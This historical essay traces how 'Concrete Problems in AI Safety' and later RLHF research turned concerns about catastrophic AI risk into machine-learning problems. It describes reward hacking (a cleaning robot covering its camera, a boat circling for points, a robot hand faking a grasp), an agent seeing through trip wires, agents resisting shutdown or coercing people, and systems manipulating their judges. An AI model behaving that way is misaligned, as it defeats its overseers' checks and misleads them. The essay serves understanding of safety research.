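"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says in its introduction that public discussion has dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective, and cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It argues that accidents can be discussed productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision, as noted by some critics". The critics it cites are Davis, for his review of Bostrom's book, and Lawrence, for his blog post about it. The paper prefers to describe the risk through practical problems with current machine learning.

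Davis and Lawrence had found the book imprecise or remote from the work of building learning systems, and a change of presentation could address that complaint. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not address Brooks's doubt that success at one task says much about general intelligence, or LeCun's claim that machines will not seek power unless someone gives them the drive. It did not need to, because a reader could reject the idea of superintelligence and still agree that a robot with a badly chosen objective will break things.

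Amodei and colleagues recast catastrophic risk as an engineering problem largely through the word "accident". They define accidents as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that arises because designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about how the system learns, or make some other error in the machine learning. This definition places the mistake with the designer, as Yudkowsky had done when he wrote about programmers who ask for the wrong thing. It leaves out deliberate misuse, which they list separately under "abuse". It also makes AI resemble other technologies, since, as they point out, nearly every engineering discipline has to deal with designs that produce unexpected harm.

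Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog on 22 June, in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He was blunter about earlier work than the paper was, calling most previous discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". He described the five problems as minor issues today that would matter for future systems. He did not mention Bostrom, Yudkowsky or superintelligence.

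### The authors and their ties to advocates

Three of the six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. Amodei had a doctorate in physics and, according to 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), had helped lead Baidu's speech-recognition project Deep Speech 2. By August 2016 he had moved to OpenAI.

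Most of the group also had ties to advocates. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that four of the authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy. He did not name the four, but the organisation had listed Amodei and Steinhardt as scientific advisors the year before. Christiano worked on the paper with a grant from FLI's research programme. In their acknowledgements, the authors thank Karnofsky, Krakovna of FLI and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, as well as Norvig of Google and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

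Karnofsky recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to judge how tractable the risks from advanced AI were, and said it showed what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. In the same week, Google presented work on the five problems as a way to make AI systems reliable, and Open Philanthropy presented it as a way to make progress on catastrophic risk, both of which fit the paper.

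### Side effects

Amodei and colleagues sort the problems by where the design goes wrong. The first two, side effects and reward hacking, come from a wrong objective function, which would cause harm even if the system learned perfectly from unlimited data.

A negative side effect is harm to something that the objective does not mention. For example, the cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If the objective has no term for the vase, the robot gets the same credit whether the vase is whole or broken, so breaking it is the better choice if it saves any time.

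Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 1 point for every step. A four-step route breaks a vase and scores 6 points, while a six-step route leaves the vase intact and scores 4. The designer would need to subtract more than 2 points for breaking the vase to make the longer route score higher.

| Route | Steps | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 for the vase | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 3 |
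|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, breaks the vase | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Long, breaks nothing | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two routes score the same when the penalty for breaking the vase is 2 points, so the robot takes the longer one only if the penalty is higher. The right number depends on the length of the detour. If the safe route took nine steps, it would earn only 1 point, and the penalty would have to exceed 5. The designer must also have thought of the vase. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that a robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and that nobody can list every such mishap in advance.

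"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers a general penalty for changing the environment. The obvious version penalises the difference between the room's present state and its starting state. This fails because the robot would resist every change, including natural ones and those made by people. If an office worker put a cup of coffee on a desk, the robot could reduce its penalty by taking the cup away.

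A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The worker's coffee then appears on both sides of the comparison, so the robot isn't penalized for it. But doing nothing can be harmful, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops. The result also depends on how the designer measures the difference between the two rooms. A spinning fan may count as unchanging or as constantly changing.

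"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising influence, so that a robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it did not plan to use the water there. Researchers already had a measure of influence called empowerment, which is the amount of information an agent's possible actions carry about its future state. An agent locked in a small room has less empowerment than it would with a key. Empowerment is a poor measure of danger, because a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses has only two positions and so counts as a single bit. Penalising empowerment might even lead a robot to smash the vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

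All this restates Russell's argument that a system will push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. "Concrete Problems" traces a version of the problem to earlier writing on "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. But it leaves out Bostrom's instrumental convergence, so LeCun could have accepted everything it says about side effects. The robot breaks the vase only because the vase is in the way. The paper remarks that a position of influence might be "convenient" for an agent, and that designers sometimes reward empowerment on purpose, but it does not claim that capable systems will tend to seek influence whatever their goals.

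### Reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward when it finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the objective. If the cleaning robot earns a reward for seeing no mess, it can disable its vision, cover the mess, or hide from people who come to report new spills. If it earns a reward for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes to clean, like the vacuum cleaner that Russell and his co-authors described.

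Suppose a cleaning robot can clean one mess per step and, after each step, loses one point for every mess it can see. The office starts with ten messes. If the robot cleans them all, it loses 9 points after the first step, 8 after the second and so on down to 0, for a total of −45. If it instead spends the first step covering its camera, it sees no messes and scores 0, the highest possible score, even though all ten messes remain.

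A robot that cannot reach its own camera can do no better than −45, so the objective works as the designer hoped until someone fits a longer arm. The advantage of cheating also grows with the number of messes. With a hundred, honest cleaning would score −4,950, while covering the camera would still score zero. Amodei and colleagues discuss capping the maximum reward as one remedy, but they point out that a cap does not stop a robot from closing its eyes, and here the best possible score is already zero.

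"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives several general causes of reward hacking. Sensors are imperfect, so designers reward what a system perceives instead of what is true. A measure that normally tracks success can also stop doing so once a system maximises it, which economists call Goodhart's law. For example, the amount of bleach a robot uses may be a fair guide to how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. By tracing such failures to common causes, the paper makes them a subject for research instead of blaming each one on a careless designer.

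Some of the evidence came from real systems. In one experiment, a program that imitated evolution was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. Reinforcement-learning agents had already found glitches that let them win video games. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concedes that designers could usually catch such faults in the simple systems of the time with little effort, but it predicts that hacks will become more common and more serious as systems grow more complex and act over longer periods.

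Reward hacking is the closest of the five problems to an older argument. Bostrom had called much the same failure "perverse instantiation". "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes it as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with the mechanism that computes its reward, and notes that MIRI had studied wireheading. Yudkowsky's favourite version was an AI that maximises smiling faces instead of human happiness and fills the universe with them. He raised this example with Amodei and Steinhardt at a strategy meeting in October 2013. According to MIRI's (2014) summary, they replied that this class of failure seemed implausible.

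Less than three years later, the two men described a robot that closes its eyes so that an office looks clean. They may have changed their minds after seeing more reinforcement learning, which Amodei took up around 2015, or they may have doubted only the scale of Yudkowsky's example. The summary of the exchange is too brief to show which, but it does show that they had rejected the argument when the example was cosmic in scale. With an office robot as the example, the same argument became one of their five problems.

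### Oversight, exploration and unfamiliar data

In the remaining problems, the designer has a good objective, or at least a good way to judge results, but harm comes from too little feedback or faulty learning.

Scalable oversight concerns objectives that are impractical to check often. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, and it could always get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object. Amodei said in an interview that nobody would buy such a robot. A practical robot has to learn from a few answers and guess the rest, and it may guess wrong. "Concrete Problems" mainly proposes training agents that see their reward only some of the time and learn to predict it otherwise. As a first experiment, it suggests showing the reward in a random 10% of attempts at a simple task, such as balancing a pole, and checking whether the agent learns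 nearly as fast. The idea draws on an informal essay by Christiano.

An older argument held that human values are too complicated to write down. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reduces this to a shortage of supervision time. One of the quicker substitutes it considers for fully checking a cleaning robot's work is whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. This moves to an office the problem in Yudkowsky's earlier example, where an AI trained to make people smile fills the universe with tiny smiling faces.

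Safe exploration has no such predecessor. A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions with unpredictable results, some of which may do lasting damage. The cleaning robot can experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers who trained robot helicopters had already faced this problem, and often solved it by programming the helicopter to climb whenever it came too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but it is unlikely to work for a system that runs a power grid. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of its problems, and mostly summarises earlier work on it.

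The fifth problem, robustness to distributional shift, arises when a system meets data unlike the data it learned from. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors may use chemicals that are too harsh for an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. A speech recogniser trained on clear recordings does badly on noisy ones and often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers, as some of the authors had seen in their own work. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls for systems that perform reasonably on new data and can detect when they are performing badly.

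Standard methods can partly correct for differences between a system's training data and the data it meets in use. One method gives extra weight to training examples that resemble the data in use. If noisy recordings make up a tenth of the training set and half of the recordings in use, each noisy one counts five times. The method assumes that the right answer for a given recording is the same in both settings, an assumption that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls untestable. It also fails when the training set contains almost nothing like the new data, as when a robot trained without pets encounters one.

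Yudkowsky's tank story is a case of distributional shift, since nobody could notice the network's mistake until the weather no longer matched the presence of tanks. At the 2013 meeting he also argued that an AI's record of seemingly nice behaviour, even with statistical guarantees, was no basis for trusting it. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a system also behaves well until its situation changes, but it recognises the change perfectly, whereas Amodei and colleagues worry about a system that fails to recognise it.

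### What survived the translation and what did not

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" keeps two of the four steps in the case for catastrophic risk, the badly specified goal and harm done as a by-product. It also keeps the claim that such harm grows with capability, and names three trends that will make it worse: more use of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. According to the paper, a system that only recommends something to a person can do limited damage, while one that controls an industrial process may cause harm that people cannot correct.

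They wrote very little about extreme intelligence or loss of control. The paper's vocabulary, leaving aside the list of references, reflects this.

| Word, with its variants | Times used | Where |
|---|---|---|
| accident | About two dozen | Mostly the opening and closing sections |
| catastrophe | 8 | The section on safe exploration |
| superintelligent | 2 | The introduction and the survey of related work |
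| manipulate | 1 | Reward hacking |
| coerce | 1 | Reward hacking |
| deceive, takeover, existential, extinction | 0 | |

The catastrophes in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are accidents such as helicopter crashes. Word counts can mislead, though, because Amodei and colleagues describe deception once without naming it. In a list of remedies, they suggest that designers plant a "trip wire", a weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, and stop any agent that exploits it. The list ends with a one-sentence version of the treacherous turn, in which a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" the trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm.

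"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats loss of control similarly. Its passage on side effects mentions, partly in brackets, the problem of making sure that an agent does not stop a person from shutting it down, but says only that this is interesting in its own right. Its discussion of agents that tamper with their own rewards notes that an agent whose reward depends on a person would have an incentive "to coerce or harm them". Readers who already knew Bostrom's book would recognise all three passages, though someone new to the subject could easily overlook them.

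"Concrete Problems" also gives modest reasons for caring about accidents. Its conclusion calls small accidents "a very concrete threat", both because of the harm they do and because they could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems. Many skeptics also worried about the field's reputation. The paper says only that the risk of larger accidents is harder to gauge and that it is prudent to prepare a principled approach, without saying how large an accident could be.

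"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" puts some distance between its authors and both the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. Near the end, it surveys other groups that work on AI safety and lists the two institutes under the heading "Futurist Community". It credits MIRI with work on several issues that appear in the paper, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and remarks that neither institute had focused much on modern machine learning. FLI's open letter appears under a different heading, as a document from within the research community, which is how FLI had wanted people to see it. The authors' own connections were not so neatly divided, since they thanked a MIRI researcher for helpful discussions and one of them had an FLI grant.

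### Tactic or conviction

One reading of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is that it set out to win over skeptics by choosing problems and language they would accept. The best evidence comes from Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote the paper and later helped start the AI company Anthropic. In *Building Anthropic*, a video conversation among the company's founders years later, Amodei says that people usually discussed AI safety in an abstruse way, and that he and Olah wanted to ground it in the machine learning of the time. Another founder, apparently Olah, calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". He explains that many people did not take safety seriously, so the aim was to collect problems that researchers agreed were reasonable and to find credible authors at several institutions. He spent a long time talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing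 it. He now values the paper more as a "consensus-building exercise" than for its choice of problems.

This explains some features of the paper. A list of agreed problems would naturally include safe exploration, which already had a large literature that had developed independently of Bostrom. Six authors from four institutions are also harder to dismiss than six from one. It also fits what the authors knew about their field. In Open Philanthropy's notes from spring 2015, *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*, Steinhardt complained that peer review at the main conferences pushed people to write defensively, in the way least likely to offend anyone. The three also said that the field spent very little time on the social impact of its work and that a funder could give researchers incentives to think about it more.

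The accident frame was older than the backlash it later helped to answer. In January 2014 Steinhardt discussed strategy with Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, and MIRI (2014) published a paraphrase of the conversation. Steinhardt said that to interest other researchers he would point to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and to society's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a similar article, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs". He believed in the larger danger himself, but agreed that most researchers would find this approach more persuasive than arguments about self-improving superintelligence.

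Steinhardt had another reason. He told Muehlhauser that he did not share all of MIRI's views about self-improving AI and disagreed with some of the first claims he saw on its website, though he still thought the problem really important. He found the argument he was recommending to MIRI convincing himself, which supports the other reading, that he and his co-authors wrote about accidents in current systems because they thought this was the right way to study the danger.

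Amodei's record also supports this. In the 2015 notes, he described a typical day at Baidu as building a speech system, testing it, looking for its strengths and weaknesses, asking what kinds of data the tests might have missed, forming a hypothesis about the errors and changing the system. In an August 2016 interview, he described his philosophy of safety research in almost the same way. Conn (2016) arranged the interview, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, after watching that summer's White House symposia on AI, where speaker after speaker insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Amodei told Baum, who directed a small institute on catastrophic risk, that science had benefited a lot from the "empirical feedback loop" of guessing at a problem, testing whether the system has it, and trying again.

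He traced his interest in safety to failures he had seen. Speech recognisers that did well on clear American speech did terribly on accented speech. Google's photo software labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, partly because its training data contained too few black people. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky for some time and found them thought-provoking. He did not rule out their extreme scenarios and was glad someone was thinking about them. He called his difference with them "tactical", meaning that it was about research method, because he wanted to work on problems he could test now.

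In the same interview he said that the five problems led to Bostrom's scenarios if one imagined them in a system more powerful than humans. This went further than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," which says only that the problems will become more important as AI advances. FLI's listeners were more likely than the paper's readers to care about the connection, but the interview was public, so skeptics could hear it too. He also reported that Etzioni and others in the field had welcomed the paper.

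An interview given to promote a paper is weak evidence of why its authors wrote it. The notes from 2013 to 2015 are better evidence, although the participants edited some of them before publication. In them, Amodei and Steinhardt doubt Yudkowsky's examples and prefer empirical work, well before they had a paper to defend. If the two had been concealing a belief in imminent catastrophe, those conversations would probably show more of it. The notes contain less about Christiano, Schulman and Mané, and the six authors may have had different motives. *Building Anthropic* is convincing about how they chose their problems and gathered support, but they could have campaigned for their method and also believed in it.

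"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is consistent with both readings. An empiricist in 2016 would have left out strategic deception because no existing system was capable of it, and someone courting skeptics would have done so because it sounded like science fiction.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also tested an old disagreement about how to recruit researchers. At the 2013 meeting, Amodei and Steinhardt had told Yudkowsky that a description in plain English was enough, because academics know how to turn a problem they understand into mathematics. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on that, and thought MIRI would have to bring a problem at least halfway to a solution before anyone outside could take it up. Amodei and Karnofsky also thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it hard. The 2016 paper followed Amodei and Steinhardt's approach. For side effects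 and reward hacking, the problems with the least previous research, it offered mostly plain descriptions and ideas that it called preliminary.

Muehlhauser had raised a different worry with Steinhardt in 2014. He said some people disliked the accident frame because they expected it to draw researchers into work of almost no value for the problem MIRI cared about. He thought the frame was worthwhile anyway, but he doubted that safety in a self-driving car and safety in a self-improving AI were the same kind of problem. Engineers can test a car, switch it off, adjust it and test it again. They might not be able to do that with a sufficiently capable AI, and Amodei's feedback loop depends on repeated attempts. Steinhardt acknowledged that the harder problems might require entirely different methods from the easier ones, but he still thought solving the easier ones first was the most promising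 way to reach the harder ones.

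## Making long-term safety work useful as ordinary machine learning research

In June 2015, a year before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Steinhardt explained to other researchers why work on today's systems might help with much more powerful ones. His essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* argued that AI deserved as much safety engineering as a bridge and, more tentatively, that it deserved extra precautions as well. If he was right that short-term and long-term safety work overlapped, advocates could choose research that would be useful immediately, even to a colleague who never thought about superintelligence.

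### Where short-term and long-term problems overlap

Steinhardt thought machine learning fell short of the bridge standard. Researchers could not easily see how a model with hundreds of thousands of parameters reached a prediction, or change one part of it without affecting the rest. They also had little idea when distributional shift would make a model fail. He cited a program that identified names in text with 92% accuracy on one dataset but 58% on another that looked very similar. He expected few of his colleagues to dispute these faults, but he saw them putting far less work into fixing the faults than into new capabilities.

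When discussing extra precautions, Steinhardt counted only harm that could affect a large part of the world's population. He listed AI-aided cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, sudden mass unemployment, opaque systems that people could no longer understand or overrule, and a highly capable AI that gained power while pursuing too narrow a goal. He thought each was unlikely but not implausible, and that together they might pose a large risk. The essay was moderate in tone, and he said he did not mean to be alarmist, but he openly discussed catastrophe with the researchers he was addressing.

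Steinhardt connected the two halves of the essay by distinguishing knowledge from values. A system that has learned something false will make wrong predictions and can use those errors to correct itself, but a system that has learned the wrong values gets no such correction from the world. A delivery robot that has a door wrongly recorded as open will soon hit the door, while one that gives too little weight to frightening pedestrians will go on delivering parcels on time. He concluded that capabilities are easier to improve than values and would remain so under any technique. This brought him close to Bostrom's conclusion, although he rejected the strongest form of the orthogonality thesis.

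It also gave him a research programme. People cannot simply label the right values for a machine, because they are often wrong about what they value, and they cannot rely on it copying human behaviour, because people often behave badly. Researchers therefore need to work out how systems can learn goals from weak and unreliable evidence, which would be useful for household robots too. Steinhardt claimed only that his research directions would bring short-term benefits "in many cases". He added that short-term and long-term work might not fully overlap, because an AI that learns fast enough could change too quickly for engineers to use trial and error.

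Advocates could point to the overlap when answering people who wanted attention for present harms. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, had called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2016) quoted her in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and questioned whether short-term and long-term issues were distinct enough to compete. Researchers don't have to choose between them if one project serves both, though many projects will not.

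### Amodei's rule for choosing research

According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of an interview that July, Amodei thought safety work should be valuable as ML research in its own right, because it let systems do new tasks, and worth doing even for someone who gave no thought to long-term safety. Such work would also have the empirical feedback loop he had praised the year before.

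Amodei reasoned that an intelligent system predicts its environment, acts on the predictions and pursues goals. Researchers had concentrated on prediction and action because many hard problems, such as winning at Go, have goals that are easy to state. If those two abilities got far enough ahead, people might build a general AI before they had much practice at giving machines complicated goals. He wanted research on goals to catch up now. He thought the danger was much greater if general AI needed only extensions of existing methods and much more computing power, because there would be less time to catch up.

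The interviewer asked why anyone should do this for altruistic reasons, since companies also want systems that do what they are told. Amodei replied that safety and transparency were hard and brought more benefit in the long run, so companies would invest too little in them. He added that the field had more promising ideas than people, and that researchers chose which ideas to explore largely by what interested them.

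That month he told 80,000 Hours that he wanted "a thread running from long term to short term things". Researchers would find a problem that weak and powerful systems share, study it in the weak ones, and update their techniques as systems improved. He acknowledged that the work might turn out to be "mostly just ML work", with no bearing on the systems people eventually built, and said he would be fine with that. That outcome would be a small loss for a researcher who likes machine learning, but a larger one for a donor who gave money to prevent a catastrophe.

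Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI were divided. Some told him they now saw how safety research could be done, while others saw machine learning work with no connection to general AI. OpenAI had about 55 employees, and its technical safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to join in a few weeks.

### From "friendly AI" to "alignment"

The problem's name changed during the same years. Yudkowsky had called the goal "friendly AI", and Bostrom wrote about "the control problem". In the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a participant from MIRI's side recalls that Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. The LessWrong forum post *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces how the term spread.

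| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Russell, in an essay | "The value alignment problem" |
| 2015 | Yudkowsky | "AI alignment" |
| 2016 | Christiano | "Alignment", though he still preferred "AI control" for part of the problem |
| April 2018 | Rohin Shah, in the first issue of his newsletter | "AI alignment" |
| July 2018 | A new research forum | The "Alignment Forum" |
| April 2020 | Wikipedia's editors | "Alignment" in place of "motivation control" |

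MIRI left out the word "value" because it did not want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem. This concern for accuracy suggests that public relations do not fully explain the new vocabulary. But "alignment" was also easier for an engineer to use because it does not suggest a hostile machine, as "friendly" does, or one that resists, as "control" does.

MIRI's titles also became milder. According to *When was the term AI alignment coined*, its first paper to use the term was "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" in 2014, which it rewrote in 2017 as "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk at Google, MIRI's executive director introduced alignment research as a subfield of AI. By 2021 the term fit easily into an ML paper. *Unsolved Problems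 in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors included Steinhardt and Schulman, listed alignment as one of four problems "ready for research" and described it as steering ML systems.

Russell kept the longer phrase when he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described its subject as "value alignment", or training machines to understand what a person really wants. In his launch statement, quoted in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots*, Russell said that having designers specify a robot's values "would probably be a disaster", so robots would "observe and learn from people" instead. The magazine described the centre's aim as making AI "more user-friendly".

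Open Philanthropy said in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that an academic centre could help establish AI safety as a field and make the subject easier for researchers to learn. It gave the Berkeley centre $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year, slightly less than MIRI's entire income in 2014.

Christiano, then finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, gave the strongest reason to study alignment in current systems. In 2016 he wrote about "prosaic" AI, meaning powerful AI that people might build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought nobody would know how to align such a system, and that building it would not necessarily teach them how. If he was right about how AI might develop, researchers working on neural networks were studying an early version of the dangerous system. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation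 with Paul Christiano*, he expected prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI did, and he was not especially pessimistic about the outcome.

### MIRI's agenda for machine learning

MIRI also began a machine learning programme in 2016. Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight areas of research. Jessica Taylor, who led the team, presented them in a talk at an effective altruism conference, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She assumed that future AI would resemble more powerful versions of current systems, that general AI might arrive within a couple of decades, and that it was a good idea to build systems for particular large tasks, such as curing cancer. She was not confident in all three assumptions but thought them plausible enough to plan for.

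In her talk about machine learning, Taylor kept more of the catastrophic-risk case than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had. She gave the example of a robot whose goal is to have a sandwich in the room. If it simply makes one, it has a 99.9% chance of success, with the remaining risk being that a person switches it off first. If it can stop people from interfering, its chance might rise to 99.9999%. Taylor added that many different goals would give a system reasons to acquire money and computing power, which is Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence.

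Taylor and her co-authors at MIRI also set a stricter test for solutions, which had to keep working on systems far more capable than any that existed. They called a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or failing to think of a particular strategy. A trip wire would fail this test if it worked only until the agent noticed it.

Even so, some of the agenda was close to ordinary ML. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cats from pictures of house cats and dogs, and then sees a wildcat. Its training pictures don't show whether a wildcat counts as a cat, so it should ask. Taylor described an existing approach called "Knows What It Knows" learning. For each new picture, the learner either estimates the probability that a person would call it a cat, or says that it doesn't know and gets to see a person's label. It fails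 if any estimate is off by more than a fixed amount, and it should not ask too often.

The learner plays by keeping several models that have done well so far and checking whether they agree. If the permitted error is 0.1, and one model's estimate for the wildcat is 0.9 while another's is 0.2, the learner requests the answer and uses it to narrow down its models. It can win with high probability if the set of possible models is small, or if the models are simple enough. The guarantee requires the set to include a correct model at the start, and Taylor acknowledged that the real world would not be in any set a machine could hold.

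MIRI kept its older, more abstract programme, which it called agent foundations. One of its questions was how an ideal reasoner should judge a mathematical statement without time to prove it. Such questions do not depend on how engineers build a system, so the work would still apply if Taylor's first assumption proved wrong. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* had already argued for starting while smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away, because there were theoretical prerequisites to work out first. Taylor hoped that people with different approaches would be less likely to miss something important. Amodei was not against formal methods, but he told 80,000 Hours that he was "pretty suspicious" of work that lacked an empirical feedback loop, because people fool themselves so easily.

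### Learning a reward from human choices

In June 2017, a joint team at OpenAI and DeepMind published the clearest example of Amodei's rule, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The team trained agents on goals that nobody had written as a formula.

Amodei had seen how badly a written formula could go wrong. He had trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there, collecting points without ever finishing the race. People can see at once that this is bad racing, even if they could not write a good scoring rule themselves. Christiano and colleagues used that ability in three processes that run at the same time:

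1. The agent acts in a game or simulator and learns to raise its predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices. Its output is the predicted reward on which the agent trains.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If R(A) is the sum of those numbers for clip A, and R(B) the sum for clip B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

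P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If the totals are 3 and 2, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose A. It predicts the same for totals of 103 and 102, because only the difference matters, as with chess ratings. Training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the choices people actually made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

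People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did, because the reward model filled in the rest.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but no success at the first level of Qbert |
| A backflip by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
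| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Success for much of the time, with confusion when the background changed |

In the driving game Enduro, agents trained with human feedback scored higher than agents trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. However, each result with human feedback on the standard tasks came from a single run, and the researchers themselves judged the clips for the backflip and the other new behaviours. They showed that the method could work cheaply, with about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage for an Atari game, but provided less evidence of how reliable it was.

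"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also reported a failure. When all the human comparisons were collected at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent exploited what it missed. To prevent this, people had to keep judging the agent's behaviour as it changed.

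Continued judging helps only if people can tell good behaviour from bad. OpenAI's blog post about the research described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added lines to the picture to help people judge depth. Taylor had raised the harder version of this problem in 2016. A system that people reward for writing good stories might plagiarise, which can be easier to do than to detect, and a system much smarter than its judges might manipulate them into giving it a high score.

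Christiano and colleagues wrote "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" so that a reader with no interest in long-term safety could value it. The abstract does not mention safety. The introduction says that better ways to specify goals would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", and just afterward cites Bostrom, Russell and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in one sentence on misaligned objectives.

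### From game clips to chatbots

OpenAI's researchers then applied the method to language. According to Filan (2021), Christiano went on to run the company's language model alignment team. People compared pieces of text written by a model instead of video clips. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used its reward to train the language model. The technique became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

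In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way, to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That November it released ChatGPT, trained with nearly the same method. Amodei's company, Anthropic, used human feedback to train its assistant Claude. By 2023, researchers commonly learned a reward function by fitting it to people's preferences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) cites Christiano and colleagues first among its examples of this practice.

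Amodei had doubted that his research would matter to later systems, but it did matter to at least the first successful chatbots. Their success showed that the method could make a system more helpful and less offensive in ways that people could check, but not that it would work on a system able to deceive the people judging it.

### Whether useful safety work speeds up AI

Critics of the approach objected that making AI more useful also makes it more profitable, which brings dangerous systems closer. ChatGPT became their main example, because a technique from safety researchers had helped make it pleasant to use and its popularity drew money and competitors into the industry. In 2017, Amodei had told 80,000 Hours that his work broadened AI progress without slowing it, and that if anything it might speed progress up "a little bit".

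Christiano used a different test for funding research. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated call for proposals, he asked for "differential progress", meaning work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. He expected to fund topics outside the usual paradigms of machine learning, or people with unusual backgrounds. If a technique brings a solution to alignment forward by a year and general AI forward by three months, humanity gains nine months. If the numbers are reversed, humanity loses nine months, even though the technique looks equally impressive in a demonstration. A technique can meet Amodei's rule in either case, so the rule cannot distinguish them.

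Amodei thought the danger came from machines that are good at predicting and acting but bad at taking on complicated goals, so he replied that research on goals would narrow that gap even if it also led to better products. He thought researchers could make progress on this only by testing their methods on real systems. OpenAI held more generally that one had to be at the forefront of AI to work on safety, and that an organisation at the forefront would be better placed to put safety measures into the final system. This is a reasonable argument for access to the best models, but any company in the race could also use it to justify going faster.

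In January 2023 Christiano defended the research in "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research". He argued that it had little effect on AI progress, since developers could have made language models nearly as useful by having them imitate good examples, and that alignment researchers needed a simple method working before they could study its failures. He also warned against assuming that progress in RLHF was progress in alignment. The 2017 paper gives some support to his first point, since it cites many earlier studies of learning from human ratings and presents its own contribution as scaling the idea up. If others would soon have done the same, the research deserves less blame for speeding up AI progress, but also less credit for improving safety.

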